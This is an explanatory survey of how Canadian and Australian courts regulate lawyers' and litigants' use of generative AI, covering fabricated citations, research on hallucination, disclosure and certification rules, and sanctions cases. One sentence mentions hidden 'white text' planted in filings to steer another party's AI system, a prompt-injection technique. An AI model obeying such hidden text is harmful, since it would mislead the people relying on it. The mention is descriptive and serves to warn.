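# How Courts Outside the United States Regulate Generative AI in Litigation

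## What courts regulate when lawyers and litigants use generative AI

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, that produces text, images or sound in response to a prompt. Lawyers use it to look for case law, summarise documents and draft arguments. People who represent themselves, whom English courts call litigants in person, often use it for legal advice as well. Since 2023, courts in many countries have had to decide how much of this to allow and on what terms. Some require parties to disclose when AI helped write a document, some forbid AI for certain documents, and some have made no new rule and punish misuse under lawyers' existing duties.

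Courts began to address generative AI in litigation after *Mata v Avianca* (2023), in which a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers for relying on judgments that ChatGPT had made up. A fabricated citation is a reference to a judgment that does not exist, or a false quotation from a real judgment or a false account of what the court decided in it. Many writers call these hallucinations. Fabricated citations matter most in common-law countries, meaning England and the places whose law descends from it, because judges there decide cases by following earlier judgments and rely on lawyers to report them honestly.

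### How a model invents a judgment

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why such a program will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text was true. Their starting point is that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Suppose someone shows a trained model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors, and counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The researchers prove this relation:

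error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of true statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from its training text, and they argue that it is small after ordinary training. The ratio is also small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one correct one.

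Sorting is easy when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, but hopeless when they don't, since nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. The argument implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage of training will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A legal citation contains some facts that follow a pattern and some that don't. The American citation 995 F.2d 348 means page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and a model that has processed thousands of citations reproduces this format perfectly. But no pattern connects the volume and page to the names of the parties. Unless the case appeared often in the training text, the model can only fill in likely details, and the result looks just like a real citation.

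Developers train models further after this stage, and could in principle train them not to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how developers grade them. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

Search tools can reduce invented legal citations when models use them. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked the sections of statutes they cited. Without search, the best models almost never invented a section, while GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal, a model with special legal training, invented 11.1% of those it cited. With a search tool, the 13 proprietary models invented few or none, but small models that rarely or never searched still invented up to 23.8%. Case law may well be harder for models than statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning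 on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which covered older models such as OpenAI's o3, reports that 66.9% of their references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of their references to laws.

### Why a false quotation is harder to catch than an invented case

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the false citations found in US court filings into five types: the case does not exist; the name and the reference belong to different cases; the page number is wrong; the quotation does not appear in the judgment; or the judgment does not support the point. In a companion article, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues note that a database lookup will expose an invented case or a mismatched name. Someone has to read the judgment to find a wrong page number, a false quotation or a false holding.

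In one example, from a federal case in Pennsylvania, an attorney cited *Blackwell v Eskin*, a real 2007 decision, for a defamation rule that the judgment does not contain. A clerk who looked up the citation would have found a case with the right name, court and year, and might reasonably have checked no further.

AI checkers catch many citation errors, but not reliably enough to replace reading the sources. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and had AI agents with access to legal databases look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the pagination of the printed reports. About three in five of the passages it flagged contained no error. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) set models an easier task, giving them a full decision from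 New York's highest court and a one-line claim about it. The strongest models labelled up to 97% of claims correctly. However, models had more trouble with claims the decision never addressed than with claims it contradicted, and they accepted some unsupported claims.

Even a real case, quoted accurately, can mislead. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissenting opinion and a controlling statute do not support the same kind of claim.

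### How often it happens

Liu and colleagues also measured how often an ordinary chatbot invents cases. They gave eight successive versions of free ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5.1 of late 2025, 92 drafting requests modelled on filings that had got people into trouble. They then checked more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw, a commercial database, and CourtListener, a free one. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if its name and reference did not match. The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a roughly even chance of containing a false one at the GPT-5.1 rate.

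These figures leave out false quotations and holdings, so they understate the problem for the models tested. But they cover only free models, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.1 several times since. The other trend the researchers found, which may last longer, is that later versions put more citations in each document and drew them from more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test of products with search tools. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions on US law and listed the points that a correct answer must contain. An answer passed only if it made every point and every source it cited checked out. Of thirteen models, all with web and case-law search, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 42.9%; without the tools it scored 8.7%. By 5 November 2026 the top score on the test's live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research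 Bench* (2026), was 55.77%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. Most failed answers left out something essential, so the remaining 44% is not a hallucination rate. A bad source was the sole reason for failure in only 4.3% of the thirteen models' runs.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford study that is still cited, found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) rejects the study as evidence about today's products, which are much better, but is just as firm that they still hallucinate. LexisNexis has retitled a 2024 post that promised "Hallucination-Free" citations and now calls them "Trustworthy".

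All such rates depend on the database used for the check. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) compared one set of AI-written text with two copies of the same national registry, made ten weeks apart. The measured rate was 15–21% with one copy and 0.1–1.1% with the other. Courts face the same difficulty on a small scale. A CourtListener lookup could not find 132 of the genuine citations in Liu and colleagues' test, so a clerk who cannot find a case in a free database has good reason to ask the lawyer about it but does not yet have proof that it was invented.

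### The documents of a lawsuit and who answers for them

Most of the courts' rules depend on the kind of document, because different people are responsible for different documents. In its interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, the Civil Justice Council (2026), which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, distinguishes four kinds of document.

A statement of case, or pleading, sets out what a party claims or denies. A lawyer usually drafts and signs it, but the client may sign its statement of truth, which confirms the facts. An advocacy document contains the legal argument. English lawyers call it a skeleton argument, Canadians a factum and South Africans heads of argument. It bears a lawyer's name but no statement of truth, and it is the most likely place for a fabricated citation because lawyers cite most of their case law there.

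A witness statement is a witness's account of the facts, as far as possible in the witness's own words. A statement that the witness swears or affirms is an affidavit. The witness is responsible for the truth of either, though a solicitor usually prepares it and also has duties. An expert report gives the opinion of a specialist, such as a surgeon or an engineer, who owes separate duties to the court and signs a separate statement of truth. The Council cites a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon in which 20% of the 525 experts had used AI in that role.

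These rules all rest on the lawyer's duty not to mislead the court, which ranks above the client's wishes. Litigants in person are responsible for everything they file and must not knowingly mislead the court, but they have no professional duties and cannot lose a licence.

### Harms besides false citations

Judges worry about confidentiality as well as invented cases. A lawyer who pastes a client's papers into a public chatbot discloses them to the company that runs it, and those papers may include documents that the other side supplied for use only in the lawsuit.

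AI can change a witness's testimony without anybody intending it. The Council says AI might affect the evidence by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" it. For example, a witness who writes "I think the light was red" and wants only better grammar may get back "The light was red", which removes a doubt that could decide the case.

AI also makes it easier to forge realistic images, video and documents with false metadata. The Council also lists "white text", words hidden in a document so that a computer reads them but a person does not, which can steer another party's AI system.

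The volume of filings is another problem. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Virginia, which observed in 2025 that AI tools help litigants without lawyers produce voluminous pleadings as well as inaccurate ones. The opposing side and the judge then have to read them.

### How a court makes a rule

Parliaments pass legislation, which binds everybody. Court systems issue practice directions (some courts call them practice notes), which tell people how to conduct proceedings before a particular court and bind litigants who represent themselves as well as lawyers. A court can also set out the law in a judgment by explaining what an existing duty requires, as the High Court did for AI in England in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lower courts must normally follow a higher court's judgment, so one decision can have much the same effect as a written rule.

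Courts enforce these rules case by case. The Council, drawing on *Ayinde*, lists public admonition, an ordinary costs order, a wasted costs order (which makes the lawyer personally pay the costs their conduct caused), striking out the case, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The court may also refer the lawyer to a regulator.

Unlike court rules, regulators' codes cover all of a lawyer's work, in or out of court, but do not apply to litigants in person. In England, the Bar Standards Board writes the code for barristers and the Solicitors Regulation Authority writes the one for solicitors. A breach can end a lawyer's career. Through regulatory referral, a judge reports a lawyer to the disciplinary body, which decides what action to take.

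Advice falls outside both. In October 2026 the Council recommended that parties declare the use of AI in witness statements and expert reports, as Legal Futures reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The recommendation did not create a new obligation, which would require a change to the rules.

### Five ways to control AI use

Courts have five main instruments. Below, "disclosure" means telling the court about the use of AI, although in English procedure it usually means handing relevant documents to the other side.

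| Instrument | What it involves | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure requirement | A filing must reveal AI use whether or not anyone asks | A lawyer who drafted two paragraphs with a chatbot writes on the first page: "I used generative AI to prepare this brief." |
| Disclosure on request | A party need reveal AI use only if the court asks | A judge who does not recognise a case asks counsel whether AI supplied it, and counsel must answer |
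| Certification requirement | A named person must state something specific about the document | A solicitor signs: "I have read every judgment cited above in a published law report." |
| Prohibition | Nobody may use AI for a given document or task, or only with the court's permission | A court bars AI from writing affidavits, so a witness who wants a chatbot to draft hers must first apply to the judge |
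| Reliance on existing duties | The court makes no AI rule and applies the old ones | A barrister cites an invented case, and the judge orders him to pay the wasted costs for misleading the court |

A rule about AI use must also define what counts as use. The Civil Justice Council would exclude what it calls administrative uses, such as spell-checking, transcription and formatting, and focus on AI that generates substantive content.

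Disclosure and certification are separate requirements. A lawyer can disclose AI use without having checked any cases, and can certify that every case is genuine without mentioning AI. Some judges require both. In May 2025, José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, ordered anyone filing an AI-assisted paper in his cases to name the tool, identify the passages it generated and certify that every citation is accurate.

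## Canada: declaring AI use in the document itself

On 23 June 2023, the day after a New York judge sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba, the province's main trial court, published a practice direction on AI. It was the first in Canada, according to Mondaq's *Phantom footnotes* (2023). Chief Justice Glenn Joyal was concerned about the "reliability and accuracy" of AI-generated information, according to Davidson's *Manitoba Court of King's Bench issues AI directive* (2023). The one-sentence rule requires anyone who has used AI to prepare material for the court to indicate in the material how they used it. The direction does not define artificial intelligence, so even a modern spell-checker might count. It provides no exemptions and no penalty. The rule is still in force with the same wording, according to Mach's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using,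 and evaluating generative AI* (2026), a survey updated in September 2026.

The Supreme Court of Yukon, the territory's trial court, followed three days later. Its direction requires anyone who relies on AI for legal research or submissions to tell the court which tool they used and for what purpose. In Law360 Canada's *Chief justice says disclosure directive aims at generative AI-aided legal research, submissions*, Chief Justice Suzanne Duncan explained that she wanted everyone in a case to know about the AI so that they could assess how reliable the tool was.

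### The Federal Court's declaration

The Federal Court hears disputes under federal law from across Canada, including immigration cases, patent cases and challenges to federal agencies. On 20 December 2023 it published a notice that went further than Manitoba's or Yukon's by specifying where the disclosure must go. A party who had used AI to create new content for a document had to say so in the document's first paragraph (Pharma in Brief, *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings*, 2024).

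Not all lawyers welcomed the notice. According to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*, the Canadian Bar Association wanted a wider and longer consultation, and the chief justice's office replied that the court's technology committee had worked on the subject for two years. Sookman (2023), a lawyer, objected that the notice seemed to cover any part of a filing, however small. He saw no reason why lawyers should not draft with AI if they verified the result.

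The Federal Court replaced the notice on 7 May 2024 with the current version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024). A party can now limit the declaration to particular passages, such as those "at paragraphs 20-30" in the sample wording. The duty applies to lawyers, self-represented parties and interveners (outsiders with permission to argue in a case). A lawyer who takes over a case must make best efforts to find out whether the earlier documents contain AI content.

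The court imposed the same duty on lawyers and people who represent themselves. It reasoned that it would be unfair to put new AI duties only on self-represented people while lawyers relied on the duties they already had.

A party must make the declaration when AI directly supplied content, a role the court says "resembles that of a co-author". The examples in this table are invented, but the answers are based on the notice.

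| What the party did | Declaration? |
|---|---|
| Pasted three paragraphs written by a chatbot into a written argument | Yes, and it can be limited to those paragraphs |
| Asked a chatbot to criticise a draft, then revised the draft by hand | No |
| Dictated an affidavit using voice-recognition software | No |
| Filed a report that an expert wrote with AI | No, but the court expects the expert to disclose the AI in the summary of methodology |
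| Filed the certified record of a federal tribunal | No |

Some common uses are harder to classify. If a lawyer writes forty pages and a chatbot cuts them to twenty, the ideas are all the lawyer's, but the chatbot chose many of the words, so "co-author" seems a fair description of it. A lawyer might also use an AI research tool to find cases and then write the argument alone. Yukon's direction names legal research and the Federal Court's notice does not, although a list of cases from a tool is arguably content that the tool supplied. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, a tribunal whose decisions often reach the Federal Court, uses a different test. Its notice, *Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings* (2026), in force since 7 September 2026, covers content that AI created or "materially changed", which would include the shortened draft.

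The court also promised that a declaration would not, in itself, count against the party making it. Whoever signs the document remains responsible for its accuracy, and the court urges parties to check AI-generated content and to cite only reliable sources such as CanLII, a free public database of Canadian law.

Under its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which update a December 2023 policy, the Federal Court has also committed not to use AI to make its judgments, the reasons for them, or its orders without first consulting the public. AI tools do assist the specialists who translate its decisions between English and French. The court has also experimented with AI-written bench memos, the summaries that law clerks normally write to prepare judges for a hearing. Paul Crampton, then its chief justice, described the test in an interview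 with Schmitz (2025), *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*. Judges received AI memos and clerks' memos on the same topics and had to guess which was which. In almost a quarter of cases, they thought the AI memo was better. Clerks were not yet using AI to draft bench memos.

In August 2026 an outside audit found dozens of inaccurate citations in the Federal Court's own decisions, and the chief justice said the court would review them, according to Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*. The errors are not evidence that judges used AI, since people miscited cases before chatbots existed.

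### Three or four declarations in a year

Almost nobody makes the declaration. The Federal Court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, and Crampton said that "only three or four" of them declared AI use, according to National Magazine's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. He said people might not be using AI to draft, might not know about the rule, or might be ignoring it. The first explanation is hard to believe, because Crampton told Schmitz in October 2025 that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, and that declarations were still very rare. Judges of the court made a YouTube video about the requirement, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*.

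Nobody knows how many declarations are missing, because many of the lawyers who raised their hands use AI only in ways that the notice exempts. But the incentives favour not declaring. Crampton explained that a declaration is meant to make the other side check the citations and evidence more carefully, so lawyers who declare invite extra scrutiny even though the court has promised not to draw an adverse inference. Those who don't declare run a risk only if somebody notices a mistake in the document.

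The court responded on 20 June 2025 by amending its general practice guidelines to warn that breaking the notice could lead to a costs order or a demand to show cause why the person was not in contempt, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*.

### Enforcement in the Federal Court

Four days later, in the immigration case *Hussein v Canada*, the court made its first order against a lawyer personally for undeclared AI use. The applicants' lawyer had asked for more time and for permission to file new evidence. The court could not find some of the cases he cited and told him to supply copies. He described them as "mis-cited". He did not admit using Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers, until after the court's fourth direction (Thiele, *Costs to be awarded in immigration proceeding*, 2025). Two of the cases did not exist.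 The tool had also invented the legal test for admitting new evidence and supported it with an unrelated case, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025). Associate Judge Catharine Moore found that his delay in disclosing the tool amounted to an attempt to mislead the court.

In the Federal Court's *Hussein v. The Minister of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship* (2025), Moore then had to decide whether the lawyer should pay personally. Canadian judges rarely order this. They ask whether the lawyer's conduct caused unnecessary costs and then, with what the case law calls extreme caution, whether the circumstances justify an order. Moore held that "the real issue" was the failure to declare the AI use rather than the use itself, and noted that the lawyer's written apology did not mention the notice. She ordered him to pay C$100.

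The sum was so small partly because the lawyer had apologised and had not charged his clients. Moore also did not think the government should benefit, because its lawyers had ignored the court's four directions and, if they noticed the invented cases, had not reported them. Crampton wanted declarations so that opponents would check more carefully, but here the opponent either did not check or did not speak up, and the court had to look for the cases itself.

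Moore also stated the rule more broadly than the notice does, writing that a party must disclose "any use of generative AI". The lawyer had used Visto.ai for references, so Moore's decision suggests that a party should declare citations found by an AI tool. A lawyer reading only the notice might not realise this.

In July 2025, in *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi*, the Federal Court considered a motion record (the bundle of documents that supports a request to the court) from Munchang Choi, who was representing himself. It cited "Fontaine v Canada, 2004 FC 1777", a case that does not exist. Choi said he had meant a real Ontario appeal called *Fontaine* and had written the reference wrongly. Justice Simon Fothergill did not accept this explanation, because Choi had cited *Fontaine* for the court's power to summon a witness and the real case is about a settlement over residential schools.

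Choi admitted using generative AI for drafting and preliminary research but never declared it, although he had learned of the rule from the Canada Industrial Relations Board, a federal labour tribunal. The Board had found that he misrepresented more than 30 authorities in 125 pages of submissions. Fothergill removed the motion record from the court file and ordered Choi to pay C$500. A later ruling counted the episode among Choi's persistent breaches of the court's rules, according to Canadian Lawyer.

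Choi, who had no lawyer, paid five times as much as the lawyer in *Hussein*, who the court found had concealed his use of AI. Choi had been warned before and still insisted he had done nothing wrong, whereas the lawyer apologised. But the C$100 the lawyer paid is hardly a deterrent, and Crampton told Schmitz the court would raise the amounts if lawyers kept "thumbing their noses" at its directions.

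Five months after that interview, the court ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs, which cover most or all of the other side's legal bill, over invented case law. It also dismissed the organisation's request for more time (Singh, 2026, *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*). In *Arora v Canadian National Railway* (2026), Associate Judge Kathleen Ring found two non-existent cases in a litigant's argument and concluded that AI was the only logical explanation, according to Canadian Lawyer. In all four cases, the court discovered the AI use because a citation was false. None of them shows what the court would do about an undeclared AI draft with no errors, and it is hard to see how the court would find one.

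### Ontario's certificate and *Ko v Li*

Ontario requires certification instead. Under rule 4.06.1(2.1) of its Rules of Civil Procedure, every factum must include a statement, signed by the party's lawyer or someone the lawyer has authorised, certifying that the signer is "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority cited in the factum". The rule does not mention AI, so the statement is required whether or not AI was used.

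The rule's first well-known test was *Ko v Li*, which involved two estate disputes and a family case. Justice Frederick Myers of the Superior Court found several kinds of error in the factum of the applicant's lawyer. According to DWW, one link led to the wrong case and another to an error page. Some of the cited cases were on unrelated subjects, and one had reached the opposite conclusion. On 6 May 2025, Myers ordered the lawyer to show cause why he should not hold her in contempt for breaking the certification rule.

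According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Deterring AI hallucinations*, she wrote to the court before the hearing to confirm that ChatGPT had invented cases and to apologise. She also said that a student under her supervision had prepared the factum. On 20 May Myers decided not to find her in contempt. His reasons, reproduced in Sookman (2025), were that the proceedings and the publicity they attracted had already served the purposes of a contempt hearing, including protecting the court's dignity. She had to complete professional training and could not bill her client for the motion.

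In September 2025 she admitted that no student had been involved and that she had prepared the factum alone. *The Saga of Ko v. Li* (Kosa and Maitman-Markowski, 2025) reports that Myers treated the false account as a possible new contempt and referred it to Ontario's Attorney General. Because she was reluctant to hire counsel and insisted on confessing, he also appointed an amicus curiae, an independent lawyer who assists the court, to make sure the process was fair. In July 2026, *'Out of character'* (Mach, 2026) reported that the Law Society Tribunal, which disciplines Ontario's lawyers, had suspended a lawyer for six months for lying about her use of ChatGPT, in what appears to be the same case. The tribunal noted that she had no disciplinary history in a 30-year career.

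Her apology saved her from a contempt finding in May, but the lie in it seems to have hurt her far more than the invented cases did. The certificate had little to do with either outcome. Myers wrote that lawyers who file fake precedents break their duties to the court whether or not AI is involved, so he could have held her accountable without the new rule. The rule adds a step before filing in which somebody has to ask whether each case is real, though a lawyer can skip that step too. In another Ontario case, a judge found that a failure to comply with rule 4.06.1 was deliberate, and the judge did not rely on the factum, according to Law360 Canada's *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts*.

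On an ordinary reading, the certificate also doesn't cover misquotation, because an authority that exists is authentic even if the factum misquotes it. In March 2026, Myers dealt with a factum containing seven false quotations from court cases and suggested they might be "the next generation of AI hallucinations". Humphreys (2026) reported in *Judge slams Ontario lawyer for filing made-up legal quotes* that the lawyer blamed human error and that Myers referred him to the Law Society.

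In June 2026 Ontario's Law Society Tribunal ordered a suspended lawyer, who was representing himself, to pay the Law Society C$31,150. An expert called it the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). The money covers the costs of his unsuccessful motions and is not simply a penalty for fake cases, though the tribunal treated his unchecked use of AI as an aggravating factor.

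### Sanctions under the ordinary rules

Judges elsewhere in Canada have imposed comparable sanctions without a declaration or certificate to rely on. The earliest leading case is *Zhang v Chen* (2024), in which a lawyer in British Columbia put cases invented by ChatGPT into an application. Justice David Masuhara called this an abuse of process and "tantamount to making a false statement to the court". He refused to order special costs, a punitive award close to the other side's full legal bill, but made the lawyer pay personally for the extra work she had caused. He also told her to review all her files before the court and report within 30 days, according to *Canadian Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026), a digest by the American College of Trial Lawyers. In *Hussein*, Moore said Masuhara had declined to make an award, but he had declined only special costs.

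*Reddy v Saroya* was the Alberta Court of Appeal's first decision on generative AI, dated 26 September 2025 according to Blakes' *Reality Check* (2025). A contractor, also a lawyer, had used AI to draft the factum for the lawyer in the case, and it cited cases that did not exist. The lawyer had banned AI tools at the firm, according to *Canadian Lawyer*, but the court still held the lawyer responsible. In 2026 it ordered the lawyer to pay costs personally under a general rule that long predates chatbots. The amount was C$17,550, according to the Ukrainian news report *Канадського адвоката оштрафували на $31 000 через вигадані ШІ судові прецеденти* (InternetUA, 2026), the highest such amount in Canada until the Ontario tribunal's order.

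Quebec's first sanction for misuse of AI came in October 2025, in *Specter Aviation v Laprade*. The Superior Court ordered Jean Laprade to pay C$5,000 for citing expert quotations and case law that do not exist (Maratta, 2025, *Quebec judge fines man $5,000 for improper use of artificial intelligence*). The court had published a notice about AI in October 2023, but Mach found that it still has no specific practice direction for lawyers. In August 2026 the province's Court of Appeal ordered another man to pay C$1,000 for citing four invented decisions, two of which he had attributed to the Supreme Court of Canada (Global News, *Quebec man must pay $1K over using fake AI-generated legal cases*).

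Dismissal can be a worse penalty for a litigant than an order to pay costs. In August 2026, a Nova Scotia court dismissed a self-represented man's appeal because his conduct, including misleading filings that he blamed on AI, had "fundamentally tainted" it (Mach, 2026, *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI*).

### Why Canada has both kinds of rule

No single body writes the rules of procedure for all of Canada's courts. Ontario's certificate is part of the province's own rules for civil cases, and the Federal Court's notice applies only in that court. A Toronto lawyer who makes the same argument in both must certify the authorities in the Ontario court and declare any AI-written paragraphs in the Federal Court. Most Canadian courts and tribunals require neither. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI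 use*, found that 167 of the 249 had no AI policy in July 2026. Only 19 required disclosure, 6 prohibited some use of AI, and most of the others with policies only told people to be careful.

Declarations and certificates also have different aims. Crampton and Duncan both wanted declarations to tell other people in the case about the AI so that they could judge what it had produced. Ontario's certificate rule makes the person who signs do the checking, and it avoids having to define AI or decide when AI becomes a co-author. But the rule's wording names only the party's lawyer. The Federal Court was worried about people without lawyers, who can make a declaration without legal training.

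A court can require both disclosure and certification. On 2 June 2026, Yukon added a certificate to its 2023 disclosure rule. The Supreme Court of Yukon's *Conditions on use of generative AI in written and oral representations* (2026) requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that they are satisfied that the legislation and legal principles they cite are authentic. In outlines of argument, the certificate must also cover cases. Anyone who fails to comply risks paying costs personally. The Ontario Land Tribunal, which hears planning disputes, combines disclosure and certification in one declaration, according to Macintosh Zheng.

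Since 1 January 2026, people who use AI in Saskatchewan's Court of King's Bench have had to check its output, but they need not disclose their use of it or sign anything. The court's *Use of Artificial Intellegence in Court Submissions* (2026) requires them to make sure that citations are real, quotations are accurate and AI summaries are faithful to the source. The quotation requirement would cover the seven false quotations in Myers's case, which Ontario's certificate arguably does not.

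A few Canadian tribunals go beyond requiring disclosure when AI is used to prepare evidence. The Canada Industrial Relations Board and the Manitoba Labour Board both prohibit AI-generated witness statements and affidavits. The Canada Industrial Relations Board has also adopted a version of the Federal Court's declaration.

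## Australia: prohibitions in New South Wales and conditional permission in the Federal Court

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, the highest court in Australia's most populous state, prohibits AI-written text in nearly all written evidence. In Canada, only a few tribunals prohibit AI-written witness statements. The New South Wales practice note, SC Gen 23, took effect on 3 February 2025 and has further rules for expert reports, legal argument and confidential documents. Fourteen months later, the Federal Court of Australia, which hears disputes under national law, published a practice note that does not ban AI from any of these documents. It relies on people's existing duties and requires them to disclose some uses of AI in evidence.

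Each Australian state has its own courts alongside the federal courts, so a Sydney lawyer may have to follow both notes in the same week.

### What the New South Wales note covers

Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued the note in November 2024, after a review of practice notes from other jurisdictions and consultation with the state's bar association and law society, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024). He amended it in January 2025, before it took effect. Changes to the state's civil procedure rules took effect the same day as the note.

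The District Court of New South Wales also adopted the note, and its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) includes the full amended text. The definition of generative AI covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and products for lawyers such as CoCounsel Core. It excludes tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or format. It also excludes search engines that return a list of websites, and legal research software that uses AI to search legislation, judgments and legal books.

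The exclusions avoid the vagueness of Manitoba's rule but are harder to apply to a product that has both excluded and covered functions. A research tool that finds ten judgments is outside the definition, but if it then writes a summary of them, it is generating substantive content and the note presumably applies.

### Witness evidence

The main prohibition, in paragraph 10, bars anyone from using generative AI to generate the content of an affidavit, a witness statement, a character reference or anything else meant to reflect a witness's evidence or opinion. It also covers other material that a party tenders in evidence or uses in cross-examination. Paragraph 12 forbids using AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's written evidence. England's Civil Justice Council has since used nearly the same words.

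The reason given in paragraph 11 is that these documents should contain a person's own knowledge. A chatbot has no knowledge of what a witness saw, but if it rewords her account, the judge will read its wording as her memory. She may still use a tool that only corrects her spelling, because the definition of generative AI excludes it.

The ban does not cover work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a statement. The note gives no examples, but a solicitor could probably use AI to build a timeline from a client's emails or suggest questions before interviewing her. Asking AI to turn the interview notes into a draft statement looks like a breach, even if the witness reads and approves every line, because AI would have generated the content.

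Solicitors usually write the first draft of a witness statement and can distort a witness's evidence as easily as a chatbot can. But a solicitor has heard the witness's account in person, can ask her what she meant, and may lose their career for attributing to her things she did not say.

Every affidavit, witness statement and character reference must also state that nobody used generative AI to generate its content or rephrase the witness's evidence. One sentence is enough, such as "No one used generative AI to generate or reword the content of this affidavit." Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration only when AI was used, so if a document has none, either nobody used AI or somebody ignored the rule. New South Wales requires the statement in all of these documents, so a missing one is easy to spot, and a witness who lies about AI in an affidavit has lied on oath. But solicitors can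 put the same sentence in every template, and witnesses may sign it without thinking.

The statement must also cover attachments that the witness prepared for the case, such as a chart of payments, but not documents that already existed, such as an old annual report. In exceptional cases the court may allow AI for an attachment, but the note does not offer this exception for the witness's own account. To get this permission, the witness's side must name the program and its version, describe its privacy settings and explain the benefit of using it.

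### Expert reports

An expert must not use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's prior permission. The application for permission must give the same details as an application for an attachment and identify the documents the expert proposes to submit to the program.

An expert who gets permission must say in the report which parts relied on AI and which program and version produced them. The expert must also attach a record of how they used the tool, including prompts and settings, unless the judge waives this requirement, for example because the record is too long. If a professional code governs the expert's use of AI, the expert must attach that as well.

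The note's examples of such uses are using software to analyse sound or video, search very large data sets or do statistical analysis. An expert in those fields may have no practical alternative to AI, and the other side's expert can use the record to test the work. Asking a chatbot to write up the expert's conclusions would also need permission, and it is hard to see what benefit the expert could claim.

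In professional negligence claims and some work injury claims, experts write reports before a judge has taken charge of the case. A party that wants to rely on an AI-assisted report must then ask for permission at the first directions hearing, where the judge sets the timetable. Lawyers and unrepresented parties must tell experts about the note when instructing them.

### Legal argument

The note allows AI to help write submissions and to prepare chronologies, indexes, witness lists, briefs, document summaries and drafts of the prosecution's case statement.

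An author who uses AI for written submissions must verify in them that every citation and reference to evidence exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. Because the duty includes accuracy, it should cover a false quotation from a real judgment, which Ontario's certificate of authenticity arguably does not. The verification also discloses that the author used AI, since only those who did must include it, but it does not have to identify the passages AI wrote.

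Under paragraph 17, the author must not do the checking solely with a generative AI tool. Bell added the word "solely" in January 2025, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *AI Practice Note* (2025). A lawyer may now use an AI checker to flag suspicious citations, but somebody must also look at the sources. Requiring this is sensible because AI checkers miss some errors and flag passages that contain none.

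### Confidential and compelled documents

Lawsuits oblige people to hand over documents they would rather keep private, so the recipient may use them only for that lawsuit. Australian lawyers call this obligation the Harman undertaking. Paragraph 9A of the note protects these documents, along with material produced on subpoena (a court order to hand over documents), information under a suppression or non-publication order, and anything legislation forbids people to publish.

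The first version of the note (District Court of New South Wales, *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines*, 2024) banned people from putting any of this material into any generative AI program. Large commercial cases depend on documents that the other side has handed over, and the ban would have stopped lawyers from using AI to review them. Mondaq (2024) published this objection within days. Lawyers also objected to the paragraph in writing and at a briefing that Bell gave in December 2024, and he rewrote it.

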